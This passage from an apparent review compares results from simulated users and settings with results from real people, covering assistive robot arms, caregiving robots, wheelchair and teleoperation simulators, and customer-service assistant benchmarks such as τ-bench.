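Point and Go reduced the average time by 31%, or 35 seconds, and mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4. Fewer button presses can explain only a little of the time saved, since each avoided switch would have to take more than nine seconds to explain all of it. People also paused less often, down from 52.7 to 31.2 times per trial, which suggests that they spent less time working out what to do next.

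These results make the virtual-reality finding somewhat more believable, because they show that changing what a joystick does can save a lot of time on a physical arm. They don't confirm the size or cause of the virtual-reality effect. Point and Go has no suggestions to read and no target to misidentify, so it avoids the two things most likely to slow down adaptive mapping outside the simulator. Its users had a third joystick axis, and they too were non-disabled.

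The learned mapping is closer to adaptive mapping, because it also changes the columns of D as the arm moves. With it, the banana task took less than half as long as with the classic control, a result similar to that of the adaptive controls in virtual reality, but the cabinet task took almost twice as long. Wang and colleagues think two axes gave people too little control for tasks that need precise movements in many directions. The German virtual-reality studies used only one task, moving a block to a target. Even if their result held exactly for that task on a physical arm, it would be a poor guide to how long the same person would need to open a cabinet.

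## Caregiving robots tested on simulated bodies and on people in virtual reality

In the adaptive-joystick studies, real people steered at every stage while the setting changed. Research on caregiving robots instead keeps the robot and the room virtual and replaces a simulated person with a real one. The robot brings a spoon to the person's mouth or a washcloth to their arm without the person steering it, so these studies are more relevant to modeling people's bodies than to joystick control.

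### Simulated people who hold still

Erickson and colleagues released the *Assistive Gym* simulator in 2019 with trained controllers, the programs that move a robot. Each controller learned one task for one robot by trial and error, in 50,000 trials of 20 seconds each. Ten times a second, it received the positions of the robot's joints and of the relevant parts of the person's body, along with the force on the robot's hand, and adjusted the arm. Its reward increased with progress, such as food reaching the mouth, and decreased with spilling, moving fast or pressing hard.

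The simulated man and woman had average heights and weights. They started each trial in a random pose and tried to hold it. Erickson and colleagues also trained controllers with simulated people who moved to help, for example by turning an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath. These simulated people learned alongside the robot and shared its reward. With this help, the success rate of the best robot for each of the five tasks rose by an average of 30.4 percentage points. In dressing, it rose from 26% to 89%.

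Erickson and colleagues suggest using the simulator to compare robots, but the comparison depends heavily on how the simulated person behaves. In four of the five tasks, a different one of the four robots earned the most reward when the simulated people helped instead of staying still. In dressing, the first-place and last-place robots swapped positions. Some of these changes may be due to luck in training, since each score comes from the best of only three training runs. Still, anyone choosing a robot this way would first have to decide how much its future users can move.

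### Replacing the simulated body with a person

In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) used a virtual-reality headset to bring real people into the simulator. They tested two robots on four tasks: feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch on the arm, and bathing the arm of someone in bed. The robots were the Jaco, the assistive arm from the joystick studies, and the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. Each of the eight robot-task pairs had its own controller, trained for 50,000 trials on motionless bodies of fixed, average height.

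Eight able-bodied people then sat in a wheelchair or lay in a hospital bed while the headset showed them the virtual robot. Their head movements controlled the head and waist of a virtual body, and a handset in each hand controlled its arms. They could move however they liked to get the robot's help. Since the robot and its surroundings were still simulated, the change in results measures the user gap.

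| Success rate | PR2, simulated people | PR2, real people | Jaco, simulated people | Jaco, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

(Each simulated figure comes from 100 trials, and each human figure from eight, one per person.)

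The two robots had the same average success rate in simulation, but with people in virtual reality the PR2 succeeded in 16 of 32 trials and the Jaco in 5. Simulation overstated the Jaco's success rate by 30 percentage points and understated the PR2's by 4.

The close match for the PR2 also holds only on average. People did better than the simulated bodies at feeding and drinking and worse at scratching and bathing, and these differences largely cancel out. People probably did better at feeding and drinking partly because they could lean toward the spoon or cup, which the simulated bodies never did.

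In some of the stranger failures, the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash in the bathing task, and the Jaco moved its arm behind the wheelchair in the scratching task. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the robots to where they were placed. The software chose a good position for the PR2 near each person, while the Jaco stayed at a fixed point on the wheelchair.

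### Torso height and a bending waist

The researchers had already noticed these failures when members of their laboratory tried the headset. They attributed them mainly to the simulated bodies, which had only one height for each sex and never bent at the waist. The controllers had probably learned movements that worked only when the shoulder, elbow and head were about where they were on those bodies. A shorter person, or one who leaned forward, put them in a combination of positions that had never come up in training.

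To fix this, the researchers varied the distance from hip to head between 50 and 70 cm for men and between 44 and 64 cm for women. They also set each of the three waist joints to a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way at the start of each trial. They then trained eight new controllers the same way. The eight participants tried both the original and the revised controllers, in random order.

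| With real people, original → revised | PR2 success | PR2 reward | Jaco success | Jaco reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 100% → 100% | 122 → 113 | 63% → 45% | 37 → 36 |
| Drinking | 75% → 75% | 502 → 458 | 0% → 42% | −92 → 199 |
| Scratching | 25% → 45% | 25 → 36 | 0% → 62% | −69 → 95 |
| Bathing | 0% → 0% | −87 → −18 | 0% → 0% | −126 → −16 |
| Average | 50% → 55% | – | 16% → 37% | – |

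The Jaco improved most, in the drinking and scratching tasks. Its feeding success fell, although its reward for that task barely changed. In bathing, neither robot ever wiped off the 30% of markers required for success, but the rewards rose considerably, so the robots were doing better than before. Participants noticed the overall improvement. On average, they disagreed that the original controllers had helped them successfully and agreed that the revised ones had.

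Three of the success rates are puzzling, because eight trials that each succeed or fail can't produce 42% or 45%. The nearest possible values are 37.5% and 50%. With either value, the Jaco's revised average would be between 34% and 41%, so the overall improvement doesn't depend on the discrepancy.

The evidence for the diagnosis itself is weaker. Participants' torso heights differed significantly from those of the original simulated bodies but not from those of the revised ones (p = 0.29). However, a test with eight people can easily miss a difference, and the participants' torsos clearly had a much narrower range (51 to 58 cm) than those in the revised simulation. The researchers also didn't train controllers with only one of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

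### An improvement that simulation could not detect

The revised controllers earned similar rewards and success rates to the original ones on simulated people, but with real people they more than doubled the Jaco's average success rate. A team that tested only in simulation would have seen no reason to adopt the better design.

This can happen whenever the bodies used for testing have the same flaw as the bodies used for training. The original controllers couldn't cope with unfamiliar heights and postures, and tests on average-sized bodies with rigid waists never expose that weakness. Running more trials makes the simulated score more precise but doesn't show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out.

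An obvious check would have been to test the original controllers on the revised bodies. If they had failed there, simulation could have revealed the problem once someone knew to vary height and waist bending. If they had done as well as the revised controllers, those two factors could not fully explain the failures with people. Erickson and colleagues report the similar scores in one sentence, without giving figures or saying which bodies they used, so either result is possible.

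Varying the simulated population, as Backman and colleagues did with their drone pilots, is a sensible precaution, but designers can vary only the factors they think of. In this case, the importance of the waist became clear only when real people moved as they pleased.

### What a headset leaves out

All eight participants were able-bodied and between 19 and 24, whereas the robots are meant for people who need help with eating or washing. This makes the user gap harder to interpret, because someone who can't move their arms or trunk may resemble the still simulated body more closely than a healthy student does. The original simulation could therefore misrepresent that person's height but represent their movement accurately.

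The comparison between controllers was also biased, because the practice trial before each task always used a revised controller. Participants therefore had some idea of how the revised robots moved but not the original ones. This may have inflated the improvement a little, but it can hardly explain why an original controller drove the robot away from the person.

Each trial lasted only 20 seconds, too short to show whether people would adapt to a robot over a whole meal. The study also used no physical robot, so it doesn't measure the setting gap. Participants could see a virtual tool press against a virtual arm but couldn't feel it, and had no reason to flinch. The controllers received the exact position of the virtual body, which a real robot would have to estimate with cameras or other sensors.

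### From virtual robots to physical ones

Several teams have moved simulation-trained controllers to physical robots, often testing them first on a stand-in for the person. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), a PR2 robot pulled the sleeve of a hospital gown onto the straight arm of a humanoid robot, succeeding in 18 of 20 trials. In *Bodies Uncovered* (2021), Puthuveetil, Kemp and Erickson had a robot remove a blanket from chosen parts of a manikin in bed. These tests pair a real robot with an artificial person, the combination that has no settled name in the military scheme.

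A robot can be much more successful at dressing a manikin than a person. In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), a robot succeeded in all 50 attempts to dress a manikin, but in only 57% of 425 attempts to dress 17 people. The manikin kept one pose and the people took five, so the gap may partly reflect the poses. The simulator predicted a related measure well, which was how much of the upper arm the sleeve covered. The controller covered 68% in simulation and 74% in matched trials with people, while a version trained without the researchers' main technique covered 34% and 26%.

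The participants in that study held their arms still, as the simulated people did, and so did the ten people in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), which added force sensing. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) let participants move their arms in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*. They first trained a controller on simulated still arms, because their cloth simulator became unstable when the arm moved, and then retrained it on 192 real dressing attempts with moving arms.

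Hao and colleagues first tried this approach in *Assistive Gym*, with 14 simulated arm movements. The retrained controller covered 64% of the upper arm, against 36% and 37% for two earlier methods. It also did best with 12 people and a physical robot, as it had in simulation. However, because the team retrained the controller separately in each setting, the result supports the retraining method but doesn't show that simulated tests could have been used to rank three finished controllers.

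Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on movement. In *GenPHRI*, they used AI models to build simulated care scenes from written instructions. They trained controllers on 100 simulated bodies that held still, then tested them on other simulated bodies and, using a physical robot, on 12 people.

| Average share of targets reached | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
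| Bathing the back and legs | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching the forearm | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, with the arm moving partway through | 92% | 63% |

In simulation, moving the arm made no difference, but with people, performance fell by 16 points. The simulated arms moved only 2 to 3 cm, while participants chose how far to move theirs. The scoring may also have hidden the problem. In simulation, passing within 2 cm of a target counted as reaching it, a margin that covers much of a 2 to 3 cm shift, whereas the physical tool had to touch the target.

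### More realistic care recipients

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried to make the simulated people more realistic in *RCareWorld*. They modelled six care recipients from clinical measurements of real people with conditions such as stroke and spinal cord injury, including muscle strength and how far each joint can move with and without help. A bathing controller succeeded in 99% of simulated trials with one of these models. On a physical robot, it succeeded in four of five trials, all with a single user whose body dimensions were similar to the model's. Five trials are far too few to measure the gap between simulated and real performance, and similar body dimensions don't imply a similar injury.

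*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person with soft tissue and joints that move when pushed. The best of three controllers completed 72.9% of washing and touching tasks, but only 56.4% when success also required keeping the force below 35% of published pain thresholds. The runner-up scored 27.9% by either measure, so the stricter rule narrowed the lead but did not change the order. The researchers propose the benchmark as a safety screen before deployment, but they adjusted the simulated body's softness to match a care manikin and did not test whether the benchmark predicts results with people. *Physical Twins* (2026) describes a more advanced manikin, a physical replica of a patient with realistic joint limits in the shoulder.

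All these bodies are passive or follow simple movements, so they can't stand in for someone being helped out of a chair, who has to push with their legs. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated person to take an active part in standing up. Training rewarded it for standing up with the robot's help and for moving like six people the team had recorded. A random setting varied its timing and posture from trial to trial, and the researchers also varied its strength. When the robot stopped lifting halfway, the simulated person never managed to stand in 60 trials, which shows that it depended on the robot's help.

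The resulting robot controller succeeded in 95.7% of simulated attempts. On a manikin, the physical robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough. A manikin can't push with its legs as the simulated person does, so this failure could be due to the change of robot, the change of partner, or both. Ban and colleagues then retrained the controller on five real demonstrations totaling less than seven minutes, after which it helped one able-bodied person to stand. They give no success rate for that test, so it can't be compared with the 95.7% in simulation.

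## Driving wheelchairs and remote robots in simulated and physical settings

Driving studies are useful for studying the setting gap because real people can drive much the same course in a simulator and in reality. A wheelchair user feels the chair tilt and speed up and judges distances by looking around the room, all of which a simulator has to imitate. The results only partly support the expectation that simulation loses less with remote robots, whose operators already work from a screen and feel none of the robot's movements.

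### Wheelchair users on three circuits

In January 2020, 31 people with neurological disorders who already relied on power wheelchairs drove three circuits at a rehabilitation centre in Rennes, France, in both a real power wheelchair and a simulator. In the simulator, a platform under the driver tilted, turned and rose to imitate the chair's movements, and a headset showed a full-scale copy of the circuit. A part from a real wheelchair converted joystick movements into wheel speeds.

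The easy circuit required driving straight, reversing and turning. The middle one added a hinged door, a doorstep, narrow corridors and a gentle ramp. The hard one had a steeper ramp and another wheelchair that crossed the driver's path. Participants drove one circuit a week, twice in each setting, starting in a randomly chosen setting.

| | Easy circuit | Middle circuit | Hard circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
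| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference | More in the simulator (p < 0.01) |
| Therapists' score for driving skill | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Mental workload | Higher in the simulator (p < 0.001) | Higher in the simulator (p = 0.01) | Higher in the simulator (p = 0.03) |
| Sickness in the simulator (0 to 48) | 4.25 | 3.43 | 4.72 |

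Drivers had few collisions on the two easier circuits in either setting, so the agreement there is weak evidence. If experienced drivers rarely hit anything, a trial of 31 people might not detect even a doubling of collision risk in the simulator. The skill score has a similar weakness, because therapists gave each manoeuvre only 0, 1 or 2 points, and most experienced drivers probably score near the top.

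Driving times are harder to interpret because the trial's results conflict with its published discussion. According to the results, drivers took longer in the simulator except on their second runs of the middle and hard circuits, but according to the discussion, the first run of the hard circuit took longer in reality.

The researchers suggest that people may have taken more risks in the simulator because a virtual wall can't hurt them. The extra mental workload is another possible cause of the collisions. This extra workload was about the same on the hard circuit as on the easy one, which suggests that much of it came from the simulator rather than the driving. But everyone did the circuits in the same order, so practice may have offset the added difficulty of the hard circuit.

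Sickness was mild throughout. The moving platform may have helped, since people tend to feel ill when they see motion that their sense of balance doesn't detect. But nobody drove with the platform switched off, so the trial didn't measure its effect.

A similar pattern appeared in an earlier experiment, in which one group of healthy young adults drove a real power wheelchair and another drove a simulator. The groups moved the joystick equally smoothly, used similar strategies and had similar difficulties, but the simulator group took longer on the harder tasks. Harder tasks may depend more on cues that a simulator reproduces badly. For example, to get through a narrow door, a driver has to judge how far the chair's corners are from the frame. In the Rennes simulator, drivers who looked down saw a blanket where their legs should be and could not see their arms.

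These results are encouraging for training, the purpose of both simulators. They provide less evidence about using simulators to test designs, because nobody compared two wheelchairs, or two kinds of assistance, in both simulated and physical settings. Each experiment estimates the simulator's error for one chair, but ranking two chairs depends on the errors for both.

### Choosing a control for one person

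A 1993 Virginia Tech project came closer to testing designs. The researchers built two inexpensive wheelchair simulators to help therapists choose which control interface to prescribe. One showed the view from the seat, and the other showed the view from behind the chair. In *The validation of a perspective-view micro-computer based wheelchair simulator*, four disabled and four able-bodied people drove both simulators and a real wheelchair along a path as wide as the chair.

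The researchers measured how often drivers crossed the edges of the path, their largest deviation from it, and their root-mean-square deviation, which gives extra weight to large errors. Average performance tended to be similar in the simulators and the real chair. On straight sections, people who did well in the simulators also tended to do well in the real chair.

This result is useful, but a therapist needs to know which interface suits each client. A simulator that correctly shows one client steering better than another with a joystick may still mispredict whether the second client would do better with a head control. To check those predictions, researchers need to have each person try several interfaces in both simulated and physical settings and see whether the same interface works best for that person in both.

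The study also had only eight participants, with one pair of scores from each. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship on the curves. Curves probably matter more to a therapist than straight sections, since a hard-to-use control is most likely to cause trouble there.

### Simulated drivers with impaired hands

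Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli (2025), in *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs*, simulated the driver as well as the wheelchair. They were interested in people whose tremor, spasms or weakness makes a joystick hard to use. Commercial wheelchairs can ignore small joystick movements, but this blocks deliberate ones too. They can also smooth out the commands, which makes the chair slower to respond. A technician has to adjust these settings by hand as a person's symptoms change.

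In the alternative Schettino and colleagues studied, a helper who knows the driver watches and corrects the steering. An algorithm then learns from recordings how the helper's corrections depend on the driver's commands and the chair's sensor readings, so it learns to help that particular person drive. If a driver's hand often jerks to the left, for instance, the algorithm can learn which leftward commands the helper cancels.

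People can play the driver and the helper in the simulator, or programs can play both. Researchers can repeat the same drive with different impairments. Schettino and colleagues used programs in both roles and found that the method could help with several impairments, worked in unfamiliar virtual buildings and gave different drivers different assistance. They qualify these claims with "at least in simulation".

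The evidence from people is much more limited. An earlier trial on a physical wheelchair tested the assistance in a different place from where the algorithm had learned it, but with only one type of impairment, one driver and one helper. Other early work added an artificial impairment to participants' joystick commands. These studies don't show that the method can adapt to a range of real drivers.

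Simulating the helper also leaves out the difficulty of learning from inconsistent help. A programmed helper can respond to the same situation in the same way every time, which gives the algorithm a clear pattern to learn. A tired caregiver may correct a swerve on one lap and let it pass on the next. The simulated results show that the algorithm can learn a clear pattern, but tests with real helpers would show whether it can cope with this kind of variation.

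Schettino and colleagues present the simulator as a way to find unstable or unsafe assistance before anyone uses the wheelchair. It is better suited to finding these faults than to approving a design, because assistance that steers a simulated driver into a wall clearly needs repair. But a poorly simulated user can also lead researchers to reject a good idea, as the laggy pilot in the lunar landing game might have done.

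A sensible next step is to use the same software to add a simulated impairment to the joystick while a non-disabled person drives. This driver can notice the assistance and adapt to it, but won't have the habits that someone develops over years of living with a tremor, so tests with the intended users would still have to follow.

### Two displays for a remote robot

Operators of remote robots often see the camera picture in one window and a map in another, and have to work out how the two fit together. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, compared this standard layout with a single three-dimensional scene. In the scene, the operator sees a model of the robot from above and behind, surrounded by the obstacles its sensors found. The camera picture hangs in front of the model and swings to the side when the camera turns.

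In the first experiment, 32 people steered a simulated robot along set routes through a maze. Eight others steered a real robot through a laboratory filled with cardboard boxes, from more than 700 metres away.

| | Standard display | 3-D display | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, simulated robot | 249 s | 212 s | 15% |
| Time, real robot | 553 s | 270 s | 51% |
| Collisions, simulated robot | 237 | 30 | 87% |
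| Collisions, real robot | 83 | 6 | 93% |

The collision counts appear to be totals for each group. The direction of both effects and the percentage reduction in collisions carried over from simulation to the real robot, but the time saved was more than seven times as large, at 283 seconds compared with 37 in simulation.

Simulated times were too short for both displays, by 58 seconds for the 3-D one and 304 seconds for the standard one. The 3-D display was still faster in simulation, but by only 37 seconds, compared with 283 seconds in the real world. A team using the simulator to decide whether the new display was worth its cost would have greatly underestimated the benefit.

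The physical experiment had only eight people and used a different course, so it can't give a precise size for the gap between simulated and physical results. But the 3-D display saved 51% of people's time on the real robot, well above the roughly 20% to 37% it generally saved in Nielsen and colleagues' simulated experiments on other tasks.

### A delay between command and response

Commands take time to reach a distant robot, and the picture showing their effect takes time to come back. Nielsen and colleagues put the delay in the first experiment at one second. Their 3-D display compensated by moving its model of the robot as soon as the operator gave a command. This may explain part of the display's large benefit.

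They later studied delay separately, with this compensation switched off. Eighteen people drove a simulated robot through mazes with each display.

| Delay | Time saved by 3-D display | Collisions avoided by 3-D display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 84% |
| 0.5 s | 26% | 65% |
| 1 s | 19% | 27% |

People took about as long with the 3-D display and a half-second delay as with the standard display and no delay, but the 3-D display's advantage in avoiding collisions shrank quickly as the delay grew. From these figures, a designer would expect an uncorrected delay on a real robot to make the 3-D display less useful, and a test without delay to exaggerate its safety benefit. The physical experiment found a larger benefit, which suggests that the compensation, or something else about the real robot, mattered a great deal. Driving the real robot with the compensation on and off would show whether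 the compensation was responsible.

In *Evaluating the Validity of Latency Effects in Robotics Simulation*, Jensen (2017) had operators use a gamepad to steer a robot past obstacles in a real space and in a virtual space of the same dimensions. They worked with no delay, a low delay or a high one. Their performance differed significantly between the real and virtual spaces.

Simulation may still be useful for deciding how much delay is acceptable, because if its error is the same at every delay, it still measures the effect of delay correctly. A study would have to test whether that effect differs between the simulated and physical settings, which an average over all the delays can't show.

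### A validated simulator with a perfect map

The delay experiment ran on USARSim, a simulator for search-and-rescue robots built on a commercial game engine. Its developers put unusual effort into checking it against reality. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2005) argued in *Validating USARsim for use in HRI research* that simulation suits studies of people driving robots well, because the robots are fairly simple and modern graphics can approximate camera video.

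Carpin, Lewis and colleagues summarize several of these checks in *USARSim*. Participants repeatedly drove either a real robot or its simulated copy while watching camera video. They used a joystick or picked points for the robot to drive to. Average times for the real and simulated robots agreed closely in all but one condition. The simulated laser range finder also closely matched a real one.

The developers compared simulated camera images with real ones by having software look for edges in both. The images agreed best when the scene was well lit. That matters for search and rescue, where a robot may have to enter a dark or dusty building.

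Nielsen and colleagues then used USARSim to test what operators should see. Twenty-four people drove a simulated robot through mazes using a map, camera video or both on each display. Twenty-one people drove a real robot of the same model through the corridors of a university building.

| Speed | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 3-D map, with or without video | 3-D map with video |
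| Second | Standard map alone | 3-D map alone, video alone, standard map with video |
| Third | Standard map with video | – |
| Slowest | Video alone | Standard map alone |

Simulation did not correctly predict how adding video to the map would affect performance with the real robot. On the standard display, video slowed people down in simulation but made them faster with the real robot. With the 3-D display, video made little difference in simulation but improved performance with the real robot.

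Map quality is a likely reason. The simulated robot built its map from perfect information, while the real one had to estimate its position and surroundings from its sensors. An operator has little need for a camera if the map is always right. The virtual robot arm in the adaptive-joystick studies had a similar advantage, because the software knew exactly where the block was.

The settings also differed in the amount of shared control. The real robot slowed down near obstacles and would not drive into them, while the operator fully controlled the simulated one. This may have affected both speed and collisions. The participants and courses were different as well.

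The combination of 3-D map and video was the fastest display with the real robot and tied for fastest in simulation. A designer choosing a complete display could therefore have relied on the simulator, but one who wanted to save money by removing the camera would have seen no reason in the simulation results to keep it.

USARSim's earlier validation couldn't have revealed this problem, because it compared people driving by camera video, and the trouble here probably came from the map. Even if a simulator has passed other tests, researchers need to check the parts their comparison depends on.

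### The same people in both settings

In Nielsen and colleagues' last experiment with both a simulated and a physical robot, the same eighteen people drove each one, so differences between groups of users can't explain the result. They steered the robot and a movable camera while searching. In the simulation, they had six minutes to look into as many cells as possible in a three-level cave and identify anyone inside. In the physical search, they looked for objects hidden among piles of foam and cardboard, with no time limit.

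In simulation, people using the 3-D display identified an average of 21.1 places and had 4.8 collisions, compared with 18.1 places and 8.6 collisions with the standard display. With the real robot, neither the number of objects found nor the total time differed significantly between the displays. The only gain Nielsen and colleagues report there is that people spent 10% less time identifying each object with the 3-D display.

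The missing time limit could explain the result on objects found. Given long enough, a careful person may find nearly everything with either display, whereas under a six-minute limit, saving time means finding more objects. The missing limit doesn't explain why the total time was no shorter. The physical course was simpler, so people may have had less need for a display that helps them find their way. Everyone also drove the real robot first, which gave them practice with both displays before the simulated test.

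Using the same people in both settings therefore rules out one possible explanation but leaves several others. A better comparison would have given both searches the same layout and time limit, and had half the participants start with each robot. Nielsen and colleagues also suspected that the task sometimes measured how nimble people's thumbs were, because novices had trouble steering the camera with a joystick while driving. If so, a better camera control might improve results more than either display.

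Horsch, Smets and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing performance and situation awareness in USAR unit tasks*, broke search-and-rescue driving into basic tasks, such as a slalom. They compared people driving a virtual robot with results from an earlier real-world experiment. Neither performance nor situation awareness (the operator's grasp of where the robot is and what surrounds it) differed significantly between the two.

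The earlier experiment appears to be the one in *Predicting performance and situation awareness of robot operators in complex situations*, in which firefighters did the elementary tasks and then drove the same robot through a staged tunnel accident. If the virtual drivers were not firefighters, the two experiments differed in their participants as well as their setting. This could affect the comparison, because Horsch and colleagues found that gaming and driving experience affected results on some tasks. Skilled gamers in a difficult simulator might score about the same as firefighters with a real robot because their skill made up for the simulator's difficulty.

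Horsch and colleagues argue that virtual tests are useful even when they don't match reality, because comparisons between conditions seem to come out the same way in virtual and real tests. This assumption is often reasonable, and the first experiment with the 3-D display supports it. Adding video to the standard map is a clear exception, because its effect reversed between the virtual and real tests.

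Two experts whom Talone, Fincannon and colleagues (2013) interviewed for *Comparing Physical And Virtual Simulation Use In Ugv Research* thought physical tests gave a better idea of real use when a person steers a vehicle directly, but saw less of an advantage when the vehicle does more by itself. That makes sense if the main problem with simulators is the feel of the controls, since an operator who only picks destinations depends less on them. But a more automated vehicle also depends more on its sensors and maps, and a simulator that makes those perfect differs from real use in another way.

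### People walking near a robot

Designers also want to know how people feel about a robot, and questionnaires raise different problems from measurements of time and collisions. In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) studied people who shared a room with a mobile robot but didn't steer it. They followed the robot around obstacles, then met it repeatedly while it led them to pieces of art.

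Forty people did this in a real laboratory, and 40 controlled an avatar in a virtual copy of it. Two more groups of 40 watched videos of the real or virtual encounters. The table combines those who took part with those who watched and shows the ratings that differed significantly between settings.

| Average rating | Real setting | Simulated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence, following task (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.55 |
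| Robot's social understanding, following task (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.56 |
| Robot's social understanding, art task (1–5) | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.45 | 3.15 |
| Effort (1–7) | 2.51 | 3.18 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.68 | 2.21 |

People in the simulated setting rated the robot as less competent but better at understanding people. Ratings of discomfort and of how sociable the robot seemed did not differ significantly between the two settings. No single correction, such as adding half a point to every simulated rating, would therefore make the two settings agree.

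The averages combine ratings from people who took part and people who only watched, and the two groups differed. In the following task, people who met the real robot rated its competence at 4.65, close to the simulated average of 4.55. People who watched videos of the real robot rated it at 5.05, which raised the real-world average. Tsoi and colleagues found no significant difference in competence ratings between meeting the robot in person and meeting it through an avatar.

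The pattern is even stronger for effort, which averaged 1.98 for people in the real laboratory and 3.53 for those controlling an avatar. For video viewers, it averaged 3.05 with the real setting and about 2.8 with the simulated one, a figure calculated from the combined average. Simulation was therefore associated with more effort only for people who took part.

In that comparison, the people who met the robot in person had answered flyers or heard about the study by word of mouth, while the other three groups came from an online recruitment service. The large difference in effort may therefore be due to differences in the people and their surroundings as well as to the simulation. Steering an avatar with a keyboard is also harder than walking, so a virtual test that let people walk normally might be less tiring.

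Other research on people's responses to robots is mixed. In a museum scenario, trust and engagement did not differ significantly between people who met a service robot in person, in virtual reality or in a simpler game-like form. Tsoi and colleagues cite work in which people gave a robot more personal space when it was physically present than when they saw it by video link. A questionnaire could miss that kind of difference, so studies of robots moving around people should also record how close people let the robot come.

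In these driving studies, success at simple manoeuvres and the direction of large performance differences carried over most reliably from simulation to physical settings. The size of a time saving was much less reliable, as were results for hard manoeuvres and for displays that depend on flawless sensor data. A simulator's raw workload scores are a poor guide to real workload, because operating the simulator can itself be tiring. A comparison of two designs could still be sound if the simulator adds about the same workload to both, but a design that takes more attention might be affected more. Checking this would require a small group of people to try both designs in both settings and rate their workload each time.

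## Customer service assistants tested on simulated customers and on people

Developers usually test customer service assistants in a simulated company, with a language model playing the customer. In 2026, two research teams had people play the customer in the same simulated companies, so their results show how much difference it makes to simulate the customer.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the assistant never sees. The assistant has the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

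One airline task is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The details below are invented, but the steps follow the benchmark's design.

1. The instruction tells the customer to ask for the cheapest economy flight after 11 a.m., with three checked bags, and to pay with the card on their account.
2. The customer asks for a flight to Seattle. The assistant asks for an account name and a date, looks up the account and searches for flights.
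3. The customer chooses a flight and mentions the bags. Company policy allows this customer two free bags, so the assistant must enter one paid bag. The booking tool would accept other numbers too, so it won't catch a mistake.
4. The assistant reads back the details, the customer agrees, and the assistant makes the booking.
5. The customer ends the conversation, and the program compares the database with the correct one.

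The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database exactly matches the single correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contain all the information the customer needed, such as a price. Otherwise they are 0. An assistant that charges for all three bags scores 0. It also scores 0 if the customer forgets to mention the third bag, even though it did nothing wrong. The score therefore depends on the customer as well as the assistant.

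Yao and colleagues ran each draft instruction with an AI assistant and rewrote it until only one outcome seemed possible. This makes automatic scoring practical, but an instruction that works for a language model may still confuse a person.

They also proposed a measure of reliability, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

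pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A task with six successes in eight runs has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. In 2024, an assistant built on GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Each repeat uses the same language model as the customer, with the same instruction. Different people may vary much more, so even a good pass^8 doesn't guarantee reliability with real customers.

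### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided all 165 tasks among 451 people in the United States, who played the customer. (This is a different team from the one that tested *SAPS*.) Three people did each task, making 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer. In this main comparison, the assistant was always GPT-5.2.

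The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models playing the user led to higher success rates than people did. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or other people led to lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to difficulty following the instructions. With 495 conversations, the human success rate has a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain the 14-point difference, though this is the largest overestimate among the 31 simulated users.

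GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, wrote quite differently from people.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also volunteered more information. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two messages, while people used 32%.

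In one task, a person trying to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode, ran into an error and wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer. In another task, the assistant brought up the wrong reservation. The human customer bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for three bags on a reservation that the assistant had just said was for a different trip.

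These two cases are illustrations. The evidence on how customers react to errors is weaker than the evidence on style, because the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach across all messages without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake.

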